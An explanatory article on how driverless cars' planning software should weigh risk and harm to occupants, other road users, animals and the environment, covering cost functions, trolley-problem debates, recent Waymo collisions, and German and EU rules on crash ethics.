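# How Driverless Cars Should Weigh Harm to People and the Environment

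## What a driverless car decides when someone may be hurt

A driverless car drives itself with no human ready to take over, at least within a set area or under set conditions. Its software sets the speed, the position in the lane and the distance to everything nearby. These choices affect how likely a collision is and how badly it would hurt people. They therefore also determine how much danger the car poses to its occupants, to people outside it, and to animals, property and the environment. Philosophers, engineers and regulators have argued for more than a decade about how the software should make these choices.

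Human drivers make the same choices, mostly on instinct. With software, as the Bavarian digital research institute bidt points out, a company has to set the principles in advance, and every car running that software then applies them. If the software regularly passes cyclists too closely, it endangers them in every city the fleet serves, not just on one driver's commute.

### Where driverless cars carry passengers

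In late 2026, passengers use driverless cars mainly as robotaxis, which they hail by app. The main US operator is Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet. At the start of September, Waymo served 14 US cities, after opening in Denver, San Diego and Tampa (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In mid-October, it opened rides to anyone with the app in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa (Waymo, 2026, *From the road*). Two weeks later, it was adding nearly 250 square miles to its service areas in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

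The Chinese business site Huxiu's *方向盘消失之后* (2026) reported that Waymo had more than 4,000 cars and gave more than half a million rides a week. Herger's *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (2026) cites Bloomberg's estimates of more than 1,200 cars around San Francisco and only dozens in Denver.

Huxiu reported that Tesla was due to open its Cybercab, a robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals, to the public on 3 September, and that Amazon's Zoox planned to start tests in Houston and San Diego the same month. Private Teslas are not driverless, because the driving software Tesla sells to their owners still needs a person watching the road. China's best-known service is Baidu's Apollo Go, with millions of rides in the big cities, according to *美 웨이모는 도쿄·中바이두는 런던…韓 자율주행 어디까지 왔나* (설, 2026). Baidu and Waymo are both testing in London, and Waymo plans to open in Tokyo in 2027.

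### From sensors to brakes

Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) supply a driverless car with raw data. Perception software turns the data into a list of objects, such as cyclists and parked vans, with their positions and sizes. Localisation software works out where the car is. *Dataflow Accelerator Architecture for Autonomous Machine Computing* (2021) describes a car its team built, in which a tracking stage then links successive sightings of each object into a past path. Prediction software extends that path into the future, and planning software uses the forecast to choose what the car does next.

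Planning usually has three layers, as described in *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025). Route planning picks the roads. Behaviour planning picks the manoeuvre, such as following, changing lanes or giving way. Trajectory planning works out the car's trajectory for the next few seconds, meaning its exact path and its speed at each point. The planner is the part of the software that compares possible trajectories and picks one. Control software then turns that trajectory into commands to the steering and brakes.

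The car repeats this cycle of perception, prediction and planning many times a second. In the road tests of *Lab2Car* (2024), which used software from the driverless-car developer Motional, perception ran 20 times a second and prediction and planning ran ten times. A car at 50 km/h covers about 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second, so it follows only that much of each trajectory before a newer one replaces it. If a cyclist ahead wobbles, a plan made a moment later can allow for it. The software usually makes a series of small adjustments rather than a single choice about whom to endanger, and some of those adjustments rule out options that later plans could have used.

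Some developers replace much of this chain with a neural network that learns to turn sensor data into driving commands. *Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Teng, Hu and colleagues, 2023) calls this end-to-end planning, as opposed to a pipeline of separate stages. Waymo's software chief, Srikanth Thirumalai, quoted by Huxiu, argues that a purely end-to-end system can fail in ways nobody can inspect. In a pipeline, an engineer can write down how much danger to a cyclist counts when the car shares out risk, whereas in a trained network that balance is somewhere in the learned parameters.

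### Passing a cyclist on a narrow road

Suppose a driverless car with one occupant comes up behind a cyclist on a narrow two-lane road as a lorry approaches from the other direction. The car can pass close to the cyclist, pass wide, or wait.

Passing close raises the chance of hitting the cyclist, who would take nearly all the injury because she has no bodywork around her. Passing wide protects her but brings the car nearer to the lorry, and in a collision with it the car's occupant would be hurt most, because the car is much lighter. Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Driving Ethics*, use nearly the same example, a car between a cyclist and a truck, to show that a small sideways shift moves risk from one person to another. If the oncoming vehicle is a motorcycle instead, passing wide mainly endangers its rider.

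A slower pass would make any collision milder, but it would keep the car beside the cyclist, and out towards the oncoming lane, for longer. Waiting takes some time and removes most of the danger, though the cyclist may still fall or a driver behind may brake too late. All driving carries some risk. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) notes that a car would never set off if its planner accepted no risk, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem.

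To compare these options, a planner needs a harm value for each possible collision, which is a number from 0 to 1 for how badly it would hurt a given person. That person's risk is the harm value multiplied by the probability of the collision. The occupant, the cyclist and the lorry driver each have their own risk on each trajectory. A cost function combines these risks, usually with other things such as travel time and comfort, into one score per trajectory, and the planner chooses the trajectory with the lowest score. Before adding the risks together, the function multiplies each kind of harm, or each person's risk, by a number called a weight. If the cyclist's risk has a weight of 2 and the occupant's has a weight of 1, the planner would accept up to two units of extra risk to the occupant to reduce the cyclist's risk by one unit, all else being equal.

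The planner that Geisslinger and colleagues published in 2022 shows how the pieces fit together:

1. It generates many candidate trajectories and works out, for each of them, a risk for every road user nearby. The probabilities come from a neural network that forecasts a spread of possible positions around each person's likeliest path.
2. It sorts the candidates by whether they meet basic requirements, one of which is a ceiling on risk. A trajectory above the ceiling is available only when no better class of trajectory exists. In their own cyclist example, overtaking breaks the ceiling and staying behind does not, so the car stays behind.
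3. It scores the candidates in the best available class with the cost function. If even the best class falls short of the requirements, the formula drops comfort and travel time and counts risk alone.
4. It carries out the cheapest trajectory for one time step and begins again.

The contentious choices are how to set the ceiling and the weights. Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately leave both open, and their trial simulations give every principle in the formula the same weight. A planner that gives no weight to people outside the car would take the close pass whenever that was safest for the occupant. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) calls such a setting "selfish" and contrasts it with one that counts the risk to everybody. It also describes an option to put extra weight on vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians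 and cyclists, who have no vehicle body around them.

Harm values like these cover only people. On the 2022 scale, a collision that injures nobody scores 0, and so would one that kills a dog or spills fuel into a stream. The cost function therefore needs separate terms for property damage and for environmental harm, which means damage to animals, plants, soil, water, air or climate. Without those terms, the planner gives these harms no weight.

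The cyclist example is a mild unavoidable-risk situation, in which every available trajectory leaves someone or something in danger. It would be much worse if the cyclist fell into the car's path just as the lorry drew level. The extreme form is a dilemma case, in which every option is certain to injure or kill someone. Dilemma cases have had by far the most public attention, and they came into the subject from a philosophical puzzle about a tram.

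### The trolley problem

Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only choose between two tracks. Five workmen are on one track and one is on the other, and anyone on the track he chooses will die. Most people say the driver should steer towards the one. Foot compared this with a judge who can stop rioters from killing five hostages only by framing and executing an innocent man. Most people recoil at this, although it would also mean one death instead of five. Foot's explanation was that the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to help them. The driver will injure somebody whichever track he chooses, so he should injure as few people as he can, whereas the judge would injure one person in order to help others.

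Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, found a gap in that answer. She replaced the driver with a bystander who can throw a switch. If the bystander does nothing, he kills nobody and lets five people die, so by Foot's reasoning he should leave the switch alone, but Thomson thought he was morally allowed to throw it. She and everyone she had asked also thought that a surgeon is not morally allowed to cut up one healthy visitor to save five patients who need organs. One difference is that the surgeon needs the visitor's body, while the bystander could save the five just as well if the man on the side track were not there. Thomson doubted that this difference settled the matter, and philosophers have debated the puzzle since.

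Foot's tram problem applies to cars with little change. Horasis' *The ethics of autonomous driving* discusses what a car should do if it is about to hit two people but could steer into a wall and kill its occupant, or if it is heading for a child but could swerve into an older person. In the wall case, unlike in Foot's, one of the possible victims is riding in the vehicle and may have paid for it.

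In the 2021 paper, Geisslinger and colleagues list three places where the comparison fails. First, deaths in the puzzle are certain, while on the road they are only more or less likely. Foot had noticed this herself, pointing out that the man on the track might find a foothold on the tunnel wall. Second, a car has a continuous range of possible paths, while the tram has only two. Third, the puzzle often leaves out how the danger arose, which may affect who should bear the risk. They add that a car has no preset track, since its software computes every trajectory, including the one straight ahead. That makes the car more like Foot's driver than Thomson's bystander, which weakens any argument that it merely let harm happen.

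Sebastian Krügel of the Technische Hochschule Ingolstadt observes that trolley-like dilemmas still dominate the ethical discussion, and how far they should shape the design of real cars is disputed. The risk formula can also represent these dilemmas. If every probability and every harm value equals 1, the tram case becomes a choice between total risks of 1 and 5.

### Moral ideas behind the rules

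Most proposals for driverless cars draw on a handful of older moral ideas and differ in how they combine them.

The simplest rule is to do the least total harm, a utilitarian view that goes back to Jeremy Bentham. The car's planning software adds up everyone's risk and chooses the trajectory with the smallest total, no matter who bears the risk. Engineers like this rule because software is good at minimising sums. Its weakness is that a low total can still include a very high risk to one person.

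In other moral theories, duties and rights limit what anyone may do to achieve a better overall outcome. One such limit is Foot's strict duty not to injure. Another is Immanuel Kant's rule, which Thomson discusses, that one must never treat a person merely as a means. A planner built on these ideas would rule out some trajectories no matter how good their overall outcomes were.

Another approach gives priority to whoever stands to suffer most. It draws on the work of the political philosopher John Rawls, and engineers usually write it as the maximin rule, under which the car chooses the trajectory that minimizes the worst injury anyone could suffer. In its pure form, the rule ignores how likely that injury is, so a remote chance of one death can outweigh near-certain serious injuries to many people.

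The final consideration is who created the danger. A pedestrian who crosses against a red light creates a risk, and many people feel that she should bear more of it than a cyclist who was riding lawfully. Geisslinger and colleagues account for this by giving less weight, though never zero, to the risk faced by a person responsible for the danger. They concede that the software will often lack the facts it needs to judge responsibility. For example, the car's sensors may not distinguish someone who runs into the road carelessly from someone fleeing an attacker.

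## Deciding which situations the rules must cover

Rules for weighing harm could cover only dilemmas like the tram driver's. They could cover all driving that carries risk, including routine maneuvers like passing a cyclist. Or they could cover both, perhaps with a different rule for each.

Academic writers have mostly started from dilemma cases. In *Ethical issues in focus by the autonomous vehicles industry*, Martinho, Herber and colleagues (2021) reviewed 238 scholarly articles on the ethics of driverless cars and found the trolley problem in more than half. Only 43 of the 238 reported empirical research. In *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, Basl and Behrends divide writers on the subject into optimists, who think trolley cases help engineers plan for crashes, and pessimists, who think they don't.

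### The case against building on dilemmas

The philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids made an early version of the pessimists' case in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars* (2016). They accept that driverless cars will crash and that somebody has to plan for it, but they argue that the tram problem is a poor model for that planning. The person at the switch decides alone, in seconds, knowing little more than how many people are on each track. A carmaker decides long in advance, with lawyers and regulators, and can consider anything it thinks relevant, including who would be responsible for the crash. It also has to reason about risks rather than fixed outcomes.

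Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* argues that each of a driverless car's successive decisions rests on several overlapping probability distributions, and that the right action may depend so heavily on context that no engineer could know it beforehand. This is a good argument against a table of instructions such as "hit the one, not the five", because no real situation would match its entries. It is a weaker argument against a cost function, which takes probabilities as input.

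Julian De Freitas and colleagues argue in *From driverless dilemmas to more practical commonsense tests for automated vehicles* (2021) that dilemma cases are unlikely to arise, hard for a car to recognise and hard for it to act on. The car would have to be moving too fast to stop, yet know who was in each possible path and have enough grip to steer accurately between them. A car with that much control can usually brake, and even late braking makes the impact milder for whoever is in front. The World Economic Forum's *Why we have the ethics of self-driving cars all wrong* (2018) points out that the trolley problem lets philosophers ignore whether the vehicle could stop in time. A car's planning software spends most of its effort on that question. Axios' *Why the "trolley problem" is the wrong way to think about AVs* (2019) suggests that media coverage of dilemma cases also feeds public distrust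 of the cars.

Considering who is at fault resolves some of the remaining dilemmas. Chris Gerdes, a Stanford engineer, thinks the existing social contract between drivers already answers them, according to Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023). Road users owe each other a duty of care. If one of them breaks it, the car should resolve the conflict with that person without involving anyone else. So if a motorcyclist cuts across the car's path, the car may brake hard and still hit him, but it shouldn't mount the pavement and hit a bystander. This approach works well when someone is clearly at fault, but helps less when a tyre bursts or a small child runs out.

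The critics would rather focus on everyday driving. Johannes Himmelreich's *Never Mind the Trolley* (2018) looks at ordinary manoeuvres, such as approaching a crossing with a poor view or turning across oncoming traffic. These raise moral questions too, since the car has to trade some people's safety against other people's time. Noah Goodall, a transport researcher, argued in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2016) that the subject is better treated as risk management. He has also pointed to a Google patent for a car that edges sideways in its lane, away from a lorry and towards a smaller car. This shifts some of the occupant's risk to the people in the smaller car, even though nobody crashes.

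To illustrate with invented numbers, if a fleet passes a million cyclists too closely each week, and each pass adds a one-in-ten-million chance of serious injury, these passes would seriously injure about five extra people a year, though no single one would look like a moral choice.

### What companies have said

Besides scholarly articles, Martinho and colleagues read 86 business and technical documents from 29 companies with permits to test automated vehicles in California. They found no discussion of trolley-like dilemmas in the company documents, although some passages contained hints of concern about extreme situations. The companies relied on traffic rules, collision-avoidance software and quick investigations, which the researchers interpreted as a strategy to limit legal liability. Companies write these documents for investors, customers and regulators, so the omission is weak evidence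 about what their engineers discuss in private.

Google's driverless cars had driven millions of miles when Andrew Chatham, an engineer on the project, said in 2016 that they had never had to choose between "the baby stroller or the grandmother", according to Techdirt's *Engineers Say If Automated Cars Experience 'The Trolley Problem,' They've Already Screwed* (2016).

The same year, an executive at Daimler, then the parent company of Mercedes-Benz, told *Car and Driver* that the company's driverless cars would protect their passengers whatever the consequences. When critics objected, Daimler denied this and said that no programmer or machine had the right to weigh one life against another. Ethics Alarms' *Self driving car ethics* (2017), a blog post about the episode, calls this reply nonsense. The post has a point, at least about risk, because Daimler's software would have to choose how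 close to pass a cyclist even if the company refused to put a value on lives.

David Twohig, who used to work for Waymo, went further in August 2026. According to Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (2026), he called the trolley problem a myth, because in theory a driverless car could never be in a situation where it couldn't prevent the accident. The French site added: "Vraiment ?" ("Really?")

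The doubt is justified. Chatham was describing how often dilemmas had come up so far, but Twohig's claim is about what is possible, so a single crash that the car could not prevent is enough to refute it. One probably happened the following month in Los Angeles. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces Waymo's report to the regulator. An SUV crossed three lanes at high speed towards an oncoming Waymo car. The Waymo car had begun to slow when the SUV hit it head-on and pushed it backwards into a streetlight. The SUV's driver went to hospital, reportedly with serious injuries. Nothing in the report suggests that the Waymo car had to choose between victims, so this was not a dilemma case.

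In 2025, an interviewer asked Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, the broader question of whether society would accept a death caused by a robot. Streetsblog's *The false trolley problem at the heart of the autonomous vehicle debate* (2025) treats this as a trolley problem too, with some deaths accepted to prevent others, and asks why policymakers don't aim for roads on which nobody dies. That is a question about whether to allow the cars at all, which a planner cannot decide, so it falls outside any rules for weighing harm in the car.

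### The case for explicit rules

An emergency that one driver will almost certainly never meet can happen repeatedly to a fleet. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year for 50 years covers 600,000 miles. Waymo's cars cover more than four million miles every week, according to Brainstorm's *How I learned to stop worrying and love my Waymo* (2026). If a type of emergency happens once in 100 million miles, that fleet meets it about twice a year. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reported that by August 2026 the company had learned from its first 200 million miles, over which it would have met that emergency twice on average.

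The cars in a fleet also share their faults, including any in how they handle emergencies. In November 2026, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles because some had entered closed freeway lanes and some had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

A car still acts in an emergency that its rules leave out. When every trajectory is terrible, a planner like the one Geisslinger and colleagues built still carries out the one it scores as least bad, using weights that its makers may have chosen with cyclists and lane changes in mind. If so, the makers have determined what the car does in an emergency they didn't consider.

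A company may still prefer not to look for situations that need a rule. The philosopher Patrick Lin pointed out in Fortune's *Autonomous car ethics* (2016) that a programmed collision is premeditated, and wondered whether that was legal. Gerdes added in the same article that driverless cars shift error from the driver to the programmer. These are reasons for a regulator to write the rule, so that the company doesn't have to choose between writing an awkward rule and having none.

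The philosopher Norbert Paulo and the legal scholar Lando Kirchmair make this case at length in *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (2025), having earlier criticised Geisslinger and colleagues' planner. They think the public has to decide whom the cars save, and that regulators should turn the answer into instructions precise enough for software. They acknowledge that real outcomes are uncertain, but defend dilemma cases as a way to hold everything else fixed and examine one moral question at a time.

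One of their experiments begins with an empty car whose brakes have failed. It is heading for five pedestrians, and the only way to save them is to send a small driverless car, with one passenger inside, into its path. Paulo and Kirchmair think this would be wrong, because it uses the passenger as a means of rescue. They do think a car may turn away from a larger group and towards a smaller one. The rules they end up with tell the car to:

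- reduce risk, which is the overarching principle
- put humans first
- ignore personal characteristics such as age and gender
- save the greater number
- respect traffic rules
- interfere actively, or kill deliberately, as little as possible.

### Hölzer's reply

Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, agrees that public opinion should inform regulation but thinks the book contains too little engineering. He works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz and wrote the article as a doctoral student at Hamburg University of Technology.

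Hölzer first questions the evidence that people prefer to save the larger group, which Paulo and Kirchmair present as perhaps their most important finding. They cite a survey by Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray that let people choose to treat both groups equally. According to the book, 81.6% still wanted to save more lives and 17.9% chose equal treatment, but Hölzer checked the survey's supplementary data and found the two figures reversed. If he has read them correctly, the rule about numbers loses much of its public support, though the philosophical arguments for it are unaffected.

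Hölzer's main objection is that cars can't do what the dilemma cases require. Their sensors cannot reliably tell a person's age or social status, and cannot always count the people present. A car that swerves may meet road users it hasn't detected, and those it has detected may react unpredictably. If it leaves the road, it may lose grip, hit an obstacle or roll over. He also thinks the book sets aside two questions that any workable law must answer: how much probabilities should matter, and how to compare injuries of different severity.

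He therefore wants braking to be the default in every crash scenario, at least until software can handle these uncertainties. He cites a UN regulation for automated lane-keeping systems, which allows a car to swerve only if swerving is at least as safe as braking for the occupants and other road users, does not cause another collision, and does not force a vehicle in the next lane to brake unmanageably hard.

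Hölzer's default is an explicit rule for dilemma cases. It leaves the risk with whoever is already in front of the car and protects people to the side. That may well be the fairest arrangement, and Hölzer notes that it fits most of Paulo and Kirchmair's rules, though they disagree about whether a car should ever swerve to save more people. But braking by default still requires some weighing of harms. Under the UN regulation's first condition, if swerving is safer for a pedestrian but slightly more dangerous for the occupant, someone has to decide whether that counts as "at least as safe". The default also applies only when a crash is imminent, so it doesn't cover the earlier choice of speed.

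### A child in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The US National Transportation Safety Board describes the collision in a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The car had just dropped off a passenger at the school and was empty. In the oncoming lane, five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign. The girl got out of the last one and ran across the road through the gap in front of it, where a large SUV hid her from the Waymo car. The car was doing 17 mph (27 km/h), braked and hit her near its front right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

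Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) puts the speed at impact below 6 mph (10 km/h). In the company's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph (23 km/h). Impact energy rises with the square of the speed, so the collision in the model would have had more than five times as much energy.

Once the girl appeared, the car could do little except brake. She was crossing from its left to its right, so steering right would have taken the car in the direction she was moving, and the queue of vehicles was on the left. The car had no occupant whose safety the software could weigh against hers. Hölzer's default and almost any reasonable cost function would have produced the same response.

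A few seconds earlier, the car had more options because it could have approached more slowly. The collision happened about 40 feet (12 metres) past the end of a 15-mph school zone, on a stretch with a 25-mph limit. At 17 mph, a car covers that distance in 1.6 seconds.

Driving 2 mph slower before anyone was visibly in danger would probably have prevented the collision. Over a fixed distance, steady braking takes a fixed amount off the square of the speed. Here that amount was about 17² − 6², or 253. If the car had still been doing 15 mph when it met the girl at the same distance, and had braked equally hard, it would have stopped before it reached her, because 15² is only 225. This estimate is rough, since the published speeds are rounded and real braking isn't perfectly steady.

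The federal inquiry focuses on this earlier choice. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened it to investigate whether the car was cautious enough near a school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby (*ODI Resume*, 2026). The agency will examine how the software is meant to behave around school zones, including whether it keeps to speed limits, and what the car did after the impact.

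Waymo's comparison doesn't settle that question. Waymo imagines a human driver "in this same situation", which seems to mean already travelling at 17 mph when the girl appears. The comparison is good evidence that the car reacted quickly, but it leaves out the possibility that an attentive human would have driven past the queue more slowly.

### A motorcyclist in London

Late on 27 June 2026, a Waymo car hit a motorcyclist on the Old Kent Road in south London. Many people who saw a photograph online took it as proof that driverless cars are dangerous. *Autonomous cars do not have to turn Britain into...* (O'Malley, 2026) reports that, according to Waymo, a person had been driving the car in manual mode.

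According to O'Malley, the software was driving the car until it stopped in traffic. The human driver then switched the software off, pulled out of the queue to turn right into a side street and hit the motorcycle, which was coming the other way. Waymo described the collision as low-speed. The rider could stand and walk immediately afterwards and declined an ambulance. The company said it was cooperating with the local authorities' review.

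The driver had several safer options before pulling out, such as staying in the queue or waiting until the oncoming lane was clearly empty. Once the car was across the motorcycle's path, the driver could do little except brake. The software made none of these choices, so the collision is not evidence of how it weighs a motorcyclist's safety.

But driverless cars do have to make the same turn, which is close to one of Himmelreich's examples. Waiting delays the occupants and the drivers behind them, while turning too early mainly endangers the rider. The planner has to balance that delay against the danger every time the car turns across traffic, whether or not anyone thinks of it as an ethical decision.

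### A test for what belongs in scope

In both collisions the decisive choice looked like ordinary driving, and neither was a dilemma case. Rules that covered only dilemma cases would not have applied to either, though two collisions are too few to show how common this is. Rules that covered only ordinary driving would also be incomplete, because a large fleet will eventually meet an emergency in which braking is not enough. The rules should therefore cover both ordinary driving and such emergencies, though the last moments before a crash may need only a simple default.

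Designers can sort situations by asking three questions about each moment at which the car could act:

1. Is the software in control, and are there at least two trajectories the car can physically follow? If not, there is nothing for the rules to decide.
2. Do those trajectories differ in the risk to any person, or in the likely harm to animals, property or the environment? If not, traffic law, travel time and comfort can settle the choice.
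3. Can the software estimate the difference reliably enough to act on it? If it can, the planner should weigh the harms. If it can't, the car should follow a default that its makers have chosen in advance, such as braking in its lane.

Rarity is not a reason to leave a situation out. It matters only when engineers decide what to work on first.

In Santa Monica, the planner should choose the car's speed past the queue. The car could have gone slower, which would have made a hidden child safer, and its makers could know in advance that children may run out near a school at drop-off time. After the girl ran out, there was probably too little time and information to compare braking with steering, so the default applies. The London turn fails the first question because a person was driving, but the same turn under software control would pass all three. A choice between an older and a younger pedestrian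 fails the third because the sensors can't reliably detect their ages. The rules must also cover a dog that runs out in front of a car with a van close behind, because hard braking may save the dog but puts the people in both vehicles at risk.

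## What laws and official guidelines already require

Most rules for driverless cars set an overall level of safety, for example by requiring the cars to drive at least as safely as a careful human. A car could meet such a standard and still always favour its occupants over cyclists. Only a few rules restrict how a car may choose between harms, and the best known come from Germany.

### The German Ethics Commission

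In 2016, Germany's transport minister appointed a commission to write ethical guidelines for automated driving. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired it, and its members included philosophers, lawyers, engineers, a bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. The transport ministry (BMVI) published the commission's twenty rules in *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017). The rules are advisory, but they shaped the statute that followed.

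The commission wanted cars to avoid getting into dilemmas. Under Rule 5, cars should drive defensively and pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users. The rule covers choices such as how fast the Waymo car drove past the queue in Santa Monica.

When danger is unavoidable, Rule 7 puts human life first. The software must accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to a person. Under this strict priority, a lower-ranked harm counts only when the options are equal on every higher-ranked one. The commission had doubts about the rule because damage to a road tanker could cause an oil spill that hurts people later. It kept the rule because engineers could program it and it would work in most cases.

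Rule 8 deals with dilemmas such as a choice between one life and another. The commission reasoned from German criminal law, under which a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully, though a court that later examines the circumstances may find that he was not to blame. A programmer has to decide in advance, without knowing the circumstances. The commission concluded that these decisions could not be standardised or programmed in a way that was beyond ethical question. Designers therefore have no instruction for how the car should respond to a dilemma, even though it will still respond in some way.

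Rule 9 has four parts:

- Software must not distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution.
- It must not offset victims against one another.
- General programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".
- People who help to create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who are not involved.

The commission reconciled the ban on offsetting victims with the permission to reduce injuries by asking when the decision is made and whether anyone can yet tell who the victims will be. In 2006, the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner, because the state would have been using innocent passengers as mere instruments. Those passengers were identifiable, but when an engineer writes a car's planning software, nobody knows whom a future crash will hurt. Software that lowers everyone's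 risk is therefore in the interest even of the people it later harms, just as a vaccination programme is in the interest of the few who turn out to react badly.

This argument requires the program to reduce the risk to every road user "in equal measure", which is a demanding condition. A setting that halves the danger to cyclists and leaves the danger to occupants unchanged makes nobody worse off, but the reduction isn't equal. A setting that protects cyclists by slightly raising the occupants' risk fails the condition even on a generous reading. Most adjustments to a planner's weights likewise lower the risk for some people by raising it for others.

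The commission also failed to agree about cases in which several people are already in imminent danger and the only question is how many to save. Minimizing deaths seemed reasonable to it in such cases, but it asked for more research. The commission therefore gives at most partial support to Paulo and Kirchmair's rule to save the greater number.

The part about uninvolved people applies most clearly to a pedestrian on the pavement, whom the car must not hit to save its occupant. It is harder to apply to a cyclist or a lorry driver, because both are taking part in traffic. The commission also did not want to require occupants to sacrifice themselves, and said their protection does not automatically rank below that of innocent people outside the car.

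### What Germany made binding in 2021

The German government adopted a plan to implement the rules in August 2017, according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*. In 2021, parliament added several sections on driverless vehicles to the Road Traffic Act. The current text, which parliament last amended in May 2026, is in the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909). It covers vehicles that drive themselves within an approved operating area. Section 1e requires each of them to have an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions:

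1. Its purpose is to avoid and reduce damage.
2. If it cannot avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, such as life, health or property, it takes account of their importance and gives human life the highest priority.
3. If danger to human lives is unavoidable, it gives no further weight to anyone's personal characteristics.

The manufacturer must declare to the Federal Motor Transport Authority that the car meets these conditions. According to the German government's notes to the bill, this declaration is enough for a transitional period wherever the authority cannot yet test a requirement. A manufacturer may therefore get approval without anyone outside the company checking how the car's planning software ranks harms.

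According to the notes, the government preferred an abstract rule because any list of individual dilemmas would be incomplete. The rule sets a framework for programmers, in line with the constitutional guarantees of human dignity and the right to life.

Section 1e omits much of Rule 9. It does not ban offsetting victims against one another, permit reducing their number, or give special protection to uninvolved people. German courts might still derive some of these rules from the constitution, as the commission did.

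The statute is also less strict than the commission's Rule 7, which ranked every personal injury above damage to property. Section 1e gives the highest priority only to human life and otherwise refers to the importance of the interests at stake. It does not settle whether a car should avoid setting a house on fire if doing so would break someone's wrist.

It also doesn't mention probability, which matters more in practice. Suppose one trajectory has a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone, and another will almost certainly cause someone to lose a leg. If the designer reads "highest priority" as a strict priority, the car must avoid the remote chance of death and accept the near-certain loss of a leg. If the designer reads it as a very large weight, the car can accept the remote chance of death instead. The wording fits both readings, but the second seems much more sensible.

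The ban on using personal characteristics also needs interpretation. The government's notes, like the commission, give age, gender, and physical or mental constitution as examples. A planner that gives extra weight to a cyclist's risk because she has no bodywork around her is probably not using a personal characteristic, since the extra weight would no longer apply if she got into a car. Giving extra weight to a child's risk because children are easier to injure is more doubtful, because age is on the list. But the ban applies only when danger to human lives is unavoidable, so a car may still slow down near a school.

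### The EU expert group's advice

In September 2020, the European Commission published *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), a report by an independent group of experts. Its twenty recommendations have no legal force. The group turned them into actions for different audiences, including manufacturers and policymakers (AIhub, *Ethics of connected and automated vehicles*, 2020).

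Their first recommendation is that automated vehicles should, at minimum, not increase physical harm to their users or to other road users, compared with a benchmark based on conventional driving. Read naturally, this applies to each group separately, so a fleet that saved many occupants but injured more pedestrians than human drivers do would fail, even if it caused less harm in total.

The EU expert group noted that some road users suffer far more harm than others relative to how much they travel. It recommended that automated vehicles help correct this, if necessary by behaving differently around pedestrians and cyclists. The German commission's argument, by contrast, depended on reducing everyone's risk equally. A designer who gives cyclists extra weight can cite the EU group in support.

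The experts did not write a separate rule for dilemmas. They thought it might be impossible to regulate exactly how a car behaves in an unavoidable crash. They held that the outcome can be ethically acceptable if it results from how the car spreads risk all the time, and if the car's makers aim for safer roads and more equality between types of road user. A cost function would therefore use the same weights in a crash as when the car passes a cyclist.

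*Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) objects that the dilemma guidelines assume an unavoidable crash and do not fully address routine driving. The criticism is only partly fair, because a car that constantly spreads risk also does so in routine driving. The group did not say how much extra risk to an occupant is acceptable for a given benefit to a cyclist, and a designer needs that figure to set the weights.

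### Other rules and standards in late 2026

The EU has since made part of this binding through Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which covers type approval of fully automated vehicles. Like the German statute, it forbids weighting by personal characteristics when a risk to human life is unavoidable. It also forbids ranking the lives of people outside the vehicle below the lives of people inside, and it directs manufacturers to consider how vulnerable other road users are. A planner with the "selfish" setting described earlier would break the ranking rule, but one that counted the occupant and the cyclist equally would not. The wording also seems to allow favouring the cyclist.

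The regulation also suggests an overall safety target of one death per ten million hours of operation, or one per 500 million kilometres at an average of 50 km/h. The regulation matters in Germany too, because section 1e accepts EU approval as an alternative to a German permit.

The United Nations sets vehicle rules that many countries adopt. In January 2026, its working party on automated vehicles approved a draft global regulation on automated driving systems and sent it for a vote in June. The draft addresses the overall level of safety by requiring a manufacturer to show, through a documented safety case, that its system is free of unreasonable risk.

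Existing UN guidelines compare automated vehicles with models of a "competent and careful" driver in situations such as another car cutting in. Suryana and colleagues point out that everyone benefits when the car handles these situations well. The models therefore work well for testing whether a car brakes in time, but not whether it shares risk fairly between an occupant and a cyclist.

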